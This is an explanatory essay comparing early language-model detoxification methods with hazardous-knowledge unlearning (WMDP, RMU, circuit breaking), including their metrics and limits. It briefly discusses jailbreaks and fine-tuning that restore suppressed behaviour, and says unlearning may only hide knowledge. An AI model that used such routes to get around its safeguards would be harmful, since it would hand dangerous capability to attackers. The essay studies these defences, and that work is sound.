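# What early language model detoxification foreshadowed about hazardous-knowledge unlearning

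## What were detoxification and hazardous-knowledge unlearning meant to remove?

Detoxification and hazardous-knowledge unlearning both try to remove something unwanted from a language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Researchers working on detoxification, mostly between 2019 and 2022, wanted to change how models talk so that they would stop producing insults, slurs and threats. From about 2024, researchers working on hazardous-knowledge unlearning wanted to remove knowledge itself, specifically facts and procedures that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Both groups had to change a large network, trained on far more text than anyone could read, without damaging the rest of it.

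### How a language model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, a step called decoding, then adds it to the text and repeats.

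Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The model starts with random parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions (1.4 billion of them in this case). It then processes an enormous body of text in batches. After each batch, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters so that the model would have given higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Nobody has to label passages as good or bad. If the text contains both recipes and abuse, the same process makes the model better at predicting both.

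Loss measures how far the predictions fall short. For a text of n tokens it is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a model that assigned equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4. Welbl and colleagues' model had a loss of 2.40 on text held back from training. Perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, expresses the same quantity on a more intuitive scale. The model's perplexity was about 11, which means its uncertainty was on average equivalent to an even choice among 11 tokens. Detoxification researchers used both measures as a rough check for damage, because a rise in either after an intervention means the model has become worse at predicting text.

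Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of text, sometimes with a different objective. It costs far less than pretraining. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before, on about 150,000 documents, compared with about 8 million in the model's original training corpus. The low cost makes fine-tuning practical both for a developer who wants to suppress a behaviour and for somebody else who wants to bring it back.

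### Toxic text and where models got it

The definition of toxicity came from comment moderation. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched a classifier called Perspective API in 2017 to fight online harassment, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of the conversation. The classifier returns the probability that a text is toxic, from 0 to 1, and researchers usually counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5. A text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it isn't necessarily nastier.

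This definition depends on how readers react. Welbl and colleagues adopted it but cautioned that judgements vary with the rater's culture and with context, and that it misses other harms, such as stereotypes that show up only across many samples. The definition can also miss dangerous content that is politely worded, such as a courteous explanation of how to poison a reservoir.

Models produced toxic text because the web contains it. Gehman and colleagues ran the classifier over GPT-2's training corpus and it labeled 4.3% of the documents toxic, or roughly 340,000. In an open replica of the corpus, it labeled 2.1% toxic. OpenAI had collected the pages by following links that Reddit users posted, and had blocked some offensive forums. Even so, at least 40,000 of the documents had also appeared on a forum that Reddit later quarantined, and 4,000 on another that it banned.

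Welbl and colleagues compared the 4.3% with 0.6% for C4, a different web corpus whose makers had already dropped pages containing words from a list of slurs and vulgar terms. They then measured how often a model with no prompt produced at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts. GPT-2 did so 33% of the time, and their own C4-trained model did so 16% of the time. The two models differ in size, design and data, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the data caused the gap. They got better evidence by retraining their own model on filtered versions of C4. With the strictest filter, which kept only 22% of the documents, the rate fell to 4%.

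Prevalence in the training data is only part of the explanation. Gehman and colleagues also gave models the first halves of ordinary, non-toxic sentences from the web. For 48% of these openings, at least one of GPT-2's 25 continuations was toxic. Another model, CTRL, was set to imitate Wikipedia. It was much milder than the others without a prompt, but it produced toxic text for 44% of the same harmless openings. Some of the worst openings were just an opening quotation mark or a phrase like "full of". So a small share of bad text in training was enough to cause toxic output in everyday use, and a developer could not prevent it by asking users to keep their prompts polite.

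### Hazardous and dual-use knowledge

Hazardous knowledge means facts and procedures that could help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sorted knowledge in these fields into three levels of hazard. The lowest level is general science, which models should keep, such as the fact that mitochondria power the cell or that ransomware is a type of malware. The middle level is expert material such as reverse genetics, which covers methods for reconstructing viruses. The highest level is working instructions for making a pathogen or disabling a power grid. Li and colleagues aimed to put the highest level out of reach by removing the middle level, which WMDP's 4,157 multiple-choice questions test.

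Much of that band is dual-use, meaning that it has both harmful and legitimate applications. A harmless textbook example is that influenza virus grows well in fertilised hens' eggs. Manufacturers have relied on this for decades to make flu vaccine, but someone who wanted the virus for a bad purpose would also need to grow it. Li and colleagues give a more contested example, viral vectors, which are engineered viruses that carry genes into cells. Gene therapy depends on them, but Li and colleagues judged that broad public access to information about vectors would bring little benefit and might do harm. A small gene-therapy laboratory could reasonably dispute that.

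The benchmark mostly leaves out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, because a model that lost it would be less useful to people preventing accidents. Its developers wrote questions on chemistry but did not try to unlearn it, because they were unsure the gain in safety would outweigh the loss in general ability. The label "hazardous" therefore depends on experts' estimates of the benefits and drawbacks of removing knowledge, unlike "toxic", which depends on how a reader is likely to react.

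Hazardous-knowledge unlearning was meant to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training to refuse dangerous questions. Refusal was already the standard safeguard, but attackers kept finding new jailbreaks. A model that no longer has the knowledge should be unable to provide it even after a successful jailbreak. Li and colleagues mainly had in mind closed models, which a company runs on its own servers. The company could apply unlearning before offering the model to the public, apply it again after a customer had fine-tuned the model, and keep an unrestricted version for approved virologists and security professionals.

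The case for removing hazardous knowledge is stronger for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but the task is also harder. A company that runs a closed model can monitor its use and filter its inputs and outputs, but these safeguards don't protect a downloaded copy. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that anyone can modify such a model and that its developer cannot recall the copies. It also cites estimates that open models trailed closed ones by only six to twelve months, which would leave little time before a dangerous ability in a leading company's model appeared in a free download. Any protection for an open-weight model must therefore be built into its parameters and survive deliberate retraining. Detoxification research mostly dealt with a milder threat, in which users came across abusive text without looking for it, whereas hazardous-knowledge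 unlearning has to deal with users who want the material and may be willing to work for it.

The word "unlearning" has a separate origin, in privacy law. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting a record from a database does nothing about its effect on a model already trained on it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, define the ideal result as the model that a developer would get by retraining from scratch without the unwanted data. If p* stands for the output probabilities of that ideal model, an unlearning method looks, among the output distributions p that it can reach, for the one closest to p*:

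p_u = argmin D(p, p*)

where D is some measure of distance between distributions. Retraining at full scale usually costs too much, so researchers settle for approximations.

The ideal is clear enough for one person's records but less clear for virology, because no one has a complete list of the documents from which a model learned the subject. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish erasing the influence of particular data from removing a capability, and consider the latter more practical for safety work. Li and colleagues also aimed to remove a capability. They assembled a forget set, a sample of biology papers and cybersecurity documents whose content the model should lose, and hoped the loss would spread to related knowledge outside the sample. They used a retain set of general encyclopaedia text to mark where the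 model's behaviour should stay the same.

### From 2019 to 2026

Research on toxic output grew quickly with GPT-2. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues found nonsense strings that made it produce racist text, and Sheng and colleagues used 60 sentence templates to show that models wrote differently about different social groups. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues released 100,000 naturally occurring sentence openings and used them to compare several remedies. They did this because companies were putting language models into products such as autocomplete, and a model that might turn abusive at any moment was hard to deploy. In 2021 Welbl and colleagues, at DeepMind, asked whether the improving scores still reflected human readers' judgments. In 2022 Lu and colleagues reduced toxic output by fine-tuning with a reward, and Ilharco and colleagues reduced it by subtracting from a model the parameter changes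 that training on toxic text produces.

Concern about weapons was rising by 2023, when AI companies and governments began to design tests of whether models could help with biological attacks. Most of those tests were private, so outside researchers had no shared way to compare methods for removing hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues published a test in 2024, along with an unlearning method now usually called RMU. A year later, developers were giving more specific warnings in their own safety documents, three of which O'Brien and colleagues cite. Google expected that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro within months might reach its critical threshold for helping novices do harm. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain such weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution.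 O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on data that left out most of the relevant biology.

Toxicity research is losing its main measurement tool, Perspective API. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will run only until December 31, 2026, partly because demand for a standalone tool has fallen. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 61 papers that used the classifier to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. Once the service stops, other researchers will have no direct way to rerun those measurements.

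### Three meanings of "foreshadowed"

To say that detoxification foreshadowed hazardous-knowledge unlearning could be a claim about descent, recurrence or prediction. The three need different evidence.

There is some evidence that hazardous-knowledge unlearning descends from detoxification, meaning that its methods grew out of the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues list the detoxification methods of Lu and of Ilharco alongside the removal of hazardous knowledge in their inventory of unlearning research, and Li and colleagues cite Ilharco's work as a source for the idea of steering a model by its internal representations. But unlearning also grew out of privacy research, and a citation shows only that someone knew of a paper. Descent in a strong sense requires that the technique itself carried over.

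Recurrence means that the two groups of researchers ran into the same difficulty independently. Both trained on web text, relied on automatic scores and tried to change one part of a network while leaving the rest alone, so a common cause is plausible. Of the three readings, this one would matter most to anyone planning another removal effort, because a difficulty with a common cause will probably turn up again.

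Gehman and colleagues came closest to predicting the problem of unlearning hazardous knowledge, which is the strongest sense in which early work could have foreshadowed it. In 2020 they wrote that models need to "unlearn" toxicity, and they asked whether further training could ever make a model fully "forget" the toxic text in its pretraining data. Researchers later asked a similar question about RMU and competing methods. Gehman and colleagues suspected that models might be memorising toxic text, or that toxic examples might be harder to unlearn because they stand out. But they asked only about toxic language and left the question open, and they did not predict that it would arise for knowledge of pathogens or software exploits.

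The sections that follow test each parallel against all three readings, and a parallel may fit more than one of them.

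## How did each effort try to remove its target?

Most researchers in both efforts changed a finished model instead of retraining one from scratch. Detoxification researchers trained models further on clean text, altered their internal computations during generation, or edited their parameters directly. Hazardous-knowledge researchers later intervened at the same points, but they could not always use the same methods, because a hazardous fact cannot be replaced with a polite version, as toxic text can. The main exception in both periods was filtering the pretraining data, which Ngo and colleagues did for harmful text in 2021 and others later did for hazardous biology.

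### Fine-tuning on curated text

Gehman and colleagues tested several methods on GPT-2, and one of the simplest was also one of the most effective. They scored the documents in an open replica of the model's training corpus, kept the least toxic 2% (about 150,000 documents), and ran ordinary next-token training over them three times. This is called domain-adaptive pretraining because the same procedure can adapt a model to a field such as medicine or law. It reduced the share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation from 48% to 23%. For openings that were themselves toxic, the share fell from 88% to 59%. When Gehman and colleagues instead ran the same amount of training on the most toxic documents, the rate for harmless openings rose to 77%.

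A small calculation shows why clean text has this effect. Suppose that after "You are such an", a model gives "angel" a probability of 0.5, "idiot" 0.3 and a single token standing for everything else 0.2. It then trains on a sentence that continues with "angel". Training raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. With an exaggerated step size of 1, the score for "angel" rises by 0.5, the score for "idiot" falls by 0.3 and the remaining score falls by 0.2. The new probabilities are 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. "Idiot" has become less likely even though the training sentence contained no insult, because probabilities must add up to 1 and "angel" has become more likely. Real training takes much smaller steps, but it changes parameters that many contexts share, so the shift also affects sentences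 that were not in the clean documents.

Training on clean text reduces rudeness because polite and rude wordings compete for the same places in a text. Facts mostly don't compete with clean text in that way. If a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", training it on polite gardening columns will give it no examples of another word in that position. The model may become slightly less likely to recall the fact as shared parameters change, but the training doesn't directly discourage that answer.

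Overwriting the fact would require text that says something else about Australia's capital, phrased in enough ways to cover how a user might ask. Eldan and Russinovich tried something like this in 2023 with the Harry Potter books. They replaced the books' distinctive names and terms with generic ones and fine-tuned a model on the resulting predictions. Li and colleagues mention this work among methods that erase broad concepts, but point out that nobody had shown such methods to work on scientific knowledge that enables misuse. Doing the same for virology would require a large supply of plausible but wrong or empty biology, and I expect some of it would leak into the biology a developer wanted to keep.

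In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison measurably changed GPT-3's behavior with far less text. They chose sensitive topics, wrote a position on each, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to questions about them. They then evaluated the result and added examples where it fell short. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior*, the dataset had 80 samples of 40 to 340 words each, about 120 kilobytes in total, or roughly one part in 470 million of GPT-3's training data. The fine-tuned models did better than both the original models and control models on toxicity scores and human ratings, and the effect grew with model size.

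GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned much about the world from eighty short answers. Solaiman and Dennison told their writers to get the facts right, but most of their rules concerned style: no first person, no anecdotes, no feelings, no colloquialisms, and a clear introductory sentence. GPT-3's training data already included plenty of encyclopaedic prose, so the samples most likely made it use that style more often. If so, a larger model, which would already be better at the style, would need fewer samples to adopt it.

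Wang and colleagues extended domain-adaptive training to larger models in 2022. They had a model generate its own training text and kept the least toxic passages. *UniDetox* (2025) distilled detoxifying text from GPT-2 XL and fine-tuned three newer, larger models on it (OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B). The text reduced toxicity in all three without any tuning for the individual model, which is further evidence that such text carries a general style.

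### Steering during generation

Other researchers left the parameters unchanged and adjusted the model's token probabilities as it generated text. The crudest method, a blocklist, sets the probability of listed swearwords and slurs to zero. In Gehman and colleagues' tests, it lowered the toxicity rate for harmless prompts only from 48% to 43%, since a model can produce abusive text without using any listed word. Another method, which raised the scores of tokens associated with non-toxic text, lowered the rate to 39%.

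PPLM, short for Plug and Play Language Models, was more ambitious. Dathathri and colleagues, who published it in 2020, combined an ordinary language model with a classifier that estimates whether text has a desired attribute. Bayes' rule gives the combination. If y is a continuation and a is the attribute "non-toxic", then

p(y | a) ∝ p(y) × p(a | y)

The language model supplies p(y), the probability of the continuation, and the classifier supplies p(a | y), the probability that this continuation is non-toxic. Suppose the model gives an insulting reply a probability of 0.7 and a civil one 0.3, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 of being non-toxic. The products are 0.14 and 0.27. Rescaled to add to 1, they become 0.34 and 0.66, so the civil reply is now more likely.

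There are too many possible continuations to do the multiplication for each one, so PPLM approximates the result by adjusting activations, the numbers that each layer computes for a token and passes to the next layer. Before choosing each token, it uses the classifier to find a small change in the activations that would make non-toxic text more likely. It makes that change, repeats the process several times (ten in Gehman and colleagues' setup), and then recomputes the next token's probabilities. A penalty keeps the altered predictions close to the original ones so that the text stays fluent.

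Gehman and colleagues needed 14 seconds per continuation with PPLM, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Because PPLM was so slow, they sampled only 10 continuations per opening from it, and 25 from the other methods. PPLM had the lowest reported toxicity rate, with 17% of harmless openings producing at least one toxic continuation, but the smaller sample favours it. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, 17% over 10 attempts would become about 37% over 25, which is worse than the 23% for domain-adaptive pretraining.

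*Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) objects that PPLM and similar methods need extra supervision and a large corpus to train a classifier, and proposes a method that doesn't need one. A more basic problem for open-weight models is that PPLM never changes the parameters, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without the steering code.

### RMU

Activation steering did not have to stay outside the model. In 2023 Turner and colleagues steered models by adding a fixed vector to their activations, such as the difference between the activations for "Love" and for "Hate". With RMU, Li and colleagues went a step further and trained a change in activations into the parameters, so that no extra code has to run when the model writes. The procedure goes as follows:

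1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model and choose one of its layers. Draw a random vector **u** of length 1, and use the same one throughout.
2. Run a forget-set passage through the model being changed. Measure how far its activations at the chosen layer lie from c·**u**, where the number c sets the length of the target.
3. Run a retain-set passage through both models. Measure how far apart their activations lie at that layer.
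4. Adjust the parameters of the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce a weighted sum of the two measurements, then repeat with new passages. To remove both biology and cybersecurity, alternate between them.

In symbols, the loss is

L = L_F + α L_R

L_F = average over forget-set tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − c·**u**‖²

L_R = average over retain-set tokens t of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

where M_updated(t) and M_frozen(t) are the activations of the changed and original models for token t, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets.

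Real activations have thousands of components, but this example uses two. If **u** is (0, 1) and c is 6, the target is (0, 6). A forget-set token with activation (3, 1) adds its squared distance from the target to the loss, which is (3 − 0)² + (1 − 6)² = 9 + 25 = 34. If training has also moved a retain-set token's activation from (2, 2) to (2, 3), that squared distance of 1 is multiplied by α, and the total loss is 34 + α.

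Suppose an update moves the forget-set activation to (2, 3) and, as a side effect, moves the retained one to (2, 4). The forget cost falls by 21 to 4 + 9 = 13, and the retain cost rises by 3α to 4α. The update therefore lowers the total only if α is below 7. With a larger α, training would favor an update that disturbs the retained text less.

PPLM can push an insult towards civil language, which the classifier recognises, but RMU has no equivalent target because a working procedure can't be reworded to be harmless and still work. RMU therefore uses a random target and makes the activations useless to the rest of the network. Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that making activations longer in the earlier layers makes them harder for the later layers to process. In the example, the activation starts with a length of about 3.2 and the target has a length of 6.

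Domain-adaptive pretraining uses curated text to remove toxicity, whereas RMU uses it as a retain set to preserve the rest of the model while the forget loss removes hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues first assembled retain sets of ordinary biology and computing text, but RMU worked better with general encyclopaedia text because text too close to the forget set could reteach the model the removed material. However, the general text protected neighbouring subjects, such as introductory virology, less well.

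RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP's biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on its cybersecurity questions. Guessing would score 25%. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a method that changes only three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

Later results on other models were weaker. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, applied RMU to four open models and combined forgetting and retained ability into a single score. RMU raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.28 to 0.40 but changed the scores of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3 by no more than 0.01. RMU's developers had tuned the method on Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, so it did best on a close relative of a model they had used. Unsuitable settings may explain the other three results,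 since Atil and colleagues found that the best α varied substantially between models and datasets. Their variant of RMU adjusts α during training and compares the directions of activations instead of their distances. It beat RMU on three of the models but scored zero on Llama.

### Circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the WMDP paper, introduced circuit breaking in 2024. Like RMU, it trains a model to have different activations on harmful text and the same activations on ordinary text. The difference lies in where the harmful activations should go. RMU pulls them towards one chosen point, whereas circuit breaking only pushes them away from where they were. Its loss on harmful text is

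max(0, cos(M_updated(t), M_frozen(t)))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the new and the original activation. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Moving the same activation, (3, 1), to (−1, 3) turns it by a right angle and brings the circuit-breaking loss to 0. RMU's loss there would still be (−1 − 0)² + (3 − 6)² = 10, because its target is (0, 6). That target has a cosine of about 0.32 with the original activation, so circuit breaking would keep moving an activation placed there.

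RMU's forget set consists of documents about a subject, while circuit breaking trains on examples of harmful answers. A circuit-broken model may therefore keep much of its knowledge of a subject and become incoherent only when it begins to give a harmful answer. In that respect, circuit breaking resembles detoxification, which also targeted what models wrote.

### Subtracting and penalising

Task-vector negation, which Ilharco and colleagues proposed in 2022, edits the parameters directly. It begins by making the model worse. A developer fine-tunes a copy on toxic text, subtracts the original parameters from the new ones to get a "task vector", and then moves the original model in the opposite direction:

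τ = θ_toxic − θ_original

θ_new = θ_original − λτ

Here θ is the full list of parameters and λ is the step size. If toxic fine-tuning moves two parameters from (0.50, −0.20) to (0.58, −0.23), the task vector is (0.08, −0.03). With λ at 0.5, the edited parameters are (0.46, −0.185).

In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-1.3B on comments with high toxicity scores, then subtracted the resulting parameter change, or task vector, from the original model. The share of strongly toxic responses fell from 15.5% to 1.0%, but perplexity rose by a third, from 12.5 to 16.6. They argued that fine-tuning on toxic comments also changes parameters that matter for language in general, and that subtraction removes both kinds of change. When they instead broke the task vector into independent components and subtracted only those that had changed a lot, the toxic share fell to zero with a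 perplexity of 12.6.

The filtering itself probably contributed little to the improvement over plain subtraction. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments first, and a version with that step but no filtering achieved most of the improvement, reaching 1.0% toxic responses at a perplexity of 12.7. *UniDetox* reports that task arithmetic gave less consistent results across models than fine-tuning on distilled text did.

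A developer can also penalise unwanted text during training. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds −ln(1 − p) to the loss whenever a model gives an unwanted token the probability p. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to increase the loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so unless something else constrains the model, training can keep damaging it long after the unwanted text has become improbable.

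### Which methods actually descended from detoxification?

Both efforts have used the word "unlearning", though most of their techniques differ. "Quark: Controllable Text Generation with Reinforced Unlearning" (Lu et al., 2022) introduced a method and tested it on toxicity. Quark samples continuations from a model, sorts them into bands by score and attaches a special token to each band. It then trains the model on the labelled text, with a penalty for drifting from the original model, and uses the best band's token when generating. This changes which kind of text the model produces on request, but it doesn't try to make the worst band impossible to produce. The model keeps training on examples from that band, labelled with its token.

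Quark's influence is easier to find in later detoxification research. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) cites it, for example. The WMDP paper does not, although it does cite other work on toxic or harmful output:

| Earlier work | Does the WMDP paper cite it? | Purpose of the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues, toxic continuations | Yes | An example of harmful model output |
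| Ngo and colleagues, pretraining filtering | Yes | An alternative way to reduce risk |
| Ilharco and colleagues, task vectors | Yes | Support for changing behaviour through representations |
| Yao and colleagues, unlearning harmful responses | Yes | Related work, and a method to compare with RMU |
| Dathathri and colleagues, PPLM | No | |
| Solaiman and Dennison, PALMS | No | |
| Lu and colleagues, Quark | No | |
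| Wang and colleagues, domain-adaptive training | No | |

Li and colleagues credit representation engineering as the inspiration for RMU. This 2023 approach by Zou and colleagues reads and controls a model's behaviour through its activations. Li and colleagues also cite Ilharco, but that connection is looser because task vectors change parameters, while RMU's loss is computed on activations. PPLM used gradients to alter activations four years before RMU, but the RMU paper doesn't cite it, so it is safer to assume that the idea arose independently. PPLM may still have influenced RMU indirectly through other steering research.

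The clearest precursor to hazardous-knowledge unlearning is a 2023 method by Yao and colleagues, which used gradient ascent to make a model unlearn harmful responses. Two more terms trained the model to give random answers to harmful questions and kept its behaviour on normal text close to the original. RMU is similar, but it works on activations instead of outputs, pushing them towards a random target on unwanted text and keeping them close to the original on other text.

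Yao's method, the one most directly linked to harmful output, removed little biology knowledge when Li and colleagues tested it against RMU. On Zephyr-7B it lowered biology accuracy only from 63.7% to 59.5%, while the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, fell from 7.33 to 1.00. Li and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, on a task for which Yao and colleagues had not designed the method, so a better-tuned version might have done less damage.

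The transfer also failed in the other direction. When Atil and colleagues applied their hazardous-knowledge objective, a modified RMU, to toxic text, it reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, compared with 6–24% for a separate objective designed for toxicity. They were arguing for separate objectives and describe the reuse as an initial attempt, so they may have put less effort into tuning it. But unmodified RMU also reduced toxicity only slightly on the four models they tested.

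## Did a better score mean that less harm remained?

A lower toxicity score usually meant that less harm remained, until scores became so low that most of the text still flagged as toxic was harmless. WMDP scores are harder to interpret. A model that answers WMDP questions at chance level may have lost the hazardous knowledge, or may still hold it in a form that a multiple-choice test doesn't detect. Researchers in both efforts relied on proxy metrics because they couldn't measure the harm itself at scale.

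### What the toxicity metrics counted

Gehman and colleagues took the 100,000 openings, or prompts, in RealToxicityPrompts from sentences on the web. Because toxic sentences are rare, they took 25,000 sentences from each of four equal bands of Perspective API toxicity scores. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic. In the standard test, a model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API scores each continuation.

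Two metrics summarise the results. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Probability of toxicity is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. If a model's highest scores on two prompts are 0.9 and 0.3, its expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and its probability of toxicity is 0.5. GPT-2's 48% on harmless openings was a probability of toxicity.

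An "at least once" metric can be high even when toxic text is uncommon. If each continuation independently has a chance p of scoring as toxic, the chance that at least one of 25 does is

1 − (1 − p)^25

| Chance for one continuation | Chance for at least one of 25 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.22 |
| 2% | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.996 |

The metric understates progress on a very toxic model because it barely changes when the toxicity rate falls from 20% to 10%. A drop from 2% to 1% nearly halves the metric.

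The formula also ignores differences between real prompts. GPT-2's 48% could mean that 48% of the harmless prompts each led to a single toxic continuation, so only 1.9% of all continuations were toxic. It could also mean that every continuation of those prompts was toxic, making the overall rate 48%. A user would see far more toxic text in the second case, but the metric would be the same.

Counting prompts this way still makes sense. A popular product produces far more than 25 outputs, so its developer cares about rare failures. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large language model of that name, argues that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application. At that rate, about one prompt in five would produce something toxic within 25 attempts.

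Expected maximum toxicity is harder to defend. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a measure of how toxic a model's worst outputs are, but a higher Perspective API score doesn't mean nastier text. A model whose highest scores fall from 0.4 to 0.2 improves on this metric even though none of its text counted as toxic before. The metric also grows with the number of attempts. For GPT-2 without a prompt, it was 0.44 over 25 attempts and 0.65 over 100.

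Both metrics magnify the classifier's mistakes. If a model never wrote anything toxic but the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of its continuations, the same formula would give the model a probability of toxicity of 0.22.

Gehman and colleagues checked the classifier, Perspective API, by hand on two small samples. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs. Perspective API was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, so text from a language model was unlike the text it normally handled. The researchers also warned that such classifiers rely heavily on individual words and overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities, such as "I'm a gay man". These errors mattered little while models produced plenty of real abuse, but they became important once detoxification had removed most of it.

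### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues tested how far the scores could fall and whether people would notice the difference. They applied three interventions to their 1.4-billion-parameter model, separately and together:

- They retrained the model on data without the documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold (0.2, 0.1 or 0.05).
- They filtered the output. The model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier accepted the first that it considered almost certainly harmless. If none qualified, it chose the one with the lowest score.
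- They steered the model during generation with PPLM.

All three methods improved scores on the automatic metrics, and they worked best in combination. Combining the strictest data filter with the other two methods cut the probability of toxicity from 0.44 to 0.01 on harmless prompts and from 0.87 to 0.08 on toxic ones. The best earlier results, from GPT-2 with PPLM, were 0.17 and 0.49. Because the new scores were so close to zero, Welbl and colleagues questioned whether further improvements would mean anything, and turned to human raters.

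The researchers selected 300 continuations for each setting, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each one. Raters saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity. Detoxified models produce few texts with high toxicity scores, so the researchers included extra ones and reweighted the ratings to compensate. Raters agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their disagreement limits how well any score can match human judgment.

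Models with lower automatic toxicity scores generally received lower toxicity ratings from people too. The interventions had therefore removed real abuse, and the classifier had ranked the models roughly correctly.

The classifier was much less reliable on the individual texts it still flagged. If its scores had worked as probabilities, as intended, at least three quarters of the continuations scoring above 0.75 would have been toxic. Raters found far fewer, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these high-scoring texts were false positives.

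A change in the base rate can produce this effect even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 continuations, 500 of them toxic, it flags 400 toxic texts and 95 harmless ones, so about four in five flags are right. Now suppose detoxification leaves only 10 toxic texts. The classifier flags 8 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten flags are wrong. The number of flags has fallen by nearly 80%, while the number of toxic texts has fallen by 98%.

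Some subjects drew more errors than others. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the texts that the model with the strictest data filter produced and that scored above 0.5. A developer who tried to eliminate the remaining flags would partly be training the model to avoid mentioning gay people, which is part of the wider loss of coverage for minority groups.

Automatic scores and human ratings also differed when Welbl and colleagues compared dialects. When prompted with tweets, the filtered model had a probability of toxicity of 0.22 for African-American English and 0.14 for a dialect associated with white Americans. Human raters judged 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect and found similar levels of toxicity for the two dialects, with average ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 (standard errors 0.03 and 0.04).

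Some mistakes happened because samples stopped after exactly 20 tokens, which could cut a word in half and leave a fragment such as "ass" that the classifier rated as toxic. Welbl and colleagues therefore gave their raters longer samples that ended with complete sentences, and the raters and the classifier tended to agree more as length increased.

So the automatic score overstated how much toxicity remained after strong detoxification. But the evidence for this comes from high-scoring texts, so it doesn't rule out that the score understated the toxicity of contemptuous text that was politely worded.

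### How WMDP stands in for dangerous knowledge

Toxicity researchers could show their raters harmful text, but Li and colleagues couldn't publish a test of how to build a weapon because it would help an attacker. So they wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it, or forms one part of it.

Specialists first modelled how an attack might proceed. For biology, the stages ran from choosing an agent, through designing, building and testing it, to releasing it. For cybersecurity, they ran from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a compromised machine. The specialists wrote four-choice questions about what an attacker would need to know at these stages, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Reviewers removed anything they considered sensitive. Two extra experts examined every biology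 and chemistry question, and lawyers assessed the dataset under US export controls. The work cost more than $200,000.

According to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), the current version has 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry), down from 4,157.

A program scores a model by giving it questions with four possible answers and checking which letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability. The model doesn't have to explain anything, plan an experiment or notice a mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a memorised fact and real understanding could get the same score, and that the test doesn't measure whether a model would give a user the information in a helpful form at the right time. The test also stays the same while threats change, and they warned that relying on it alone could create a false sense of safety.

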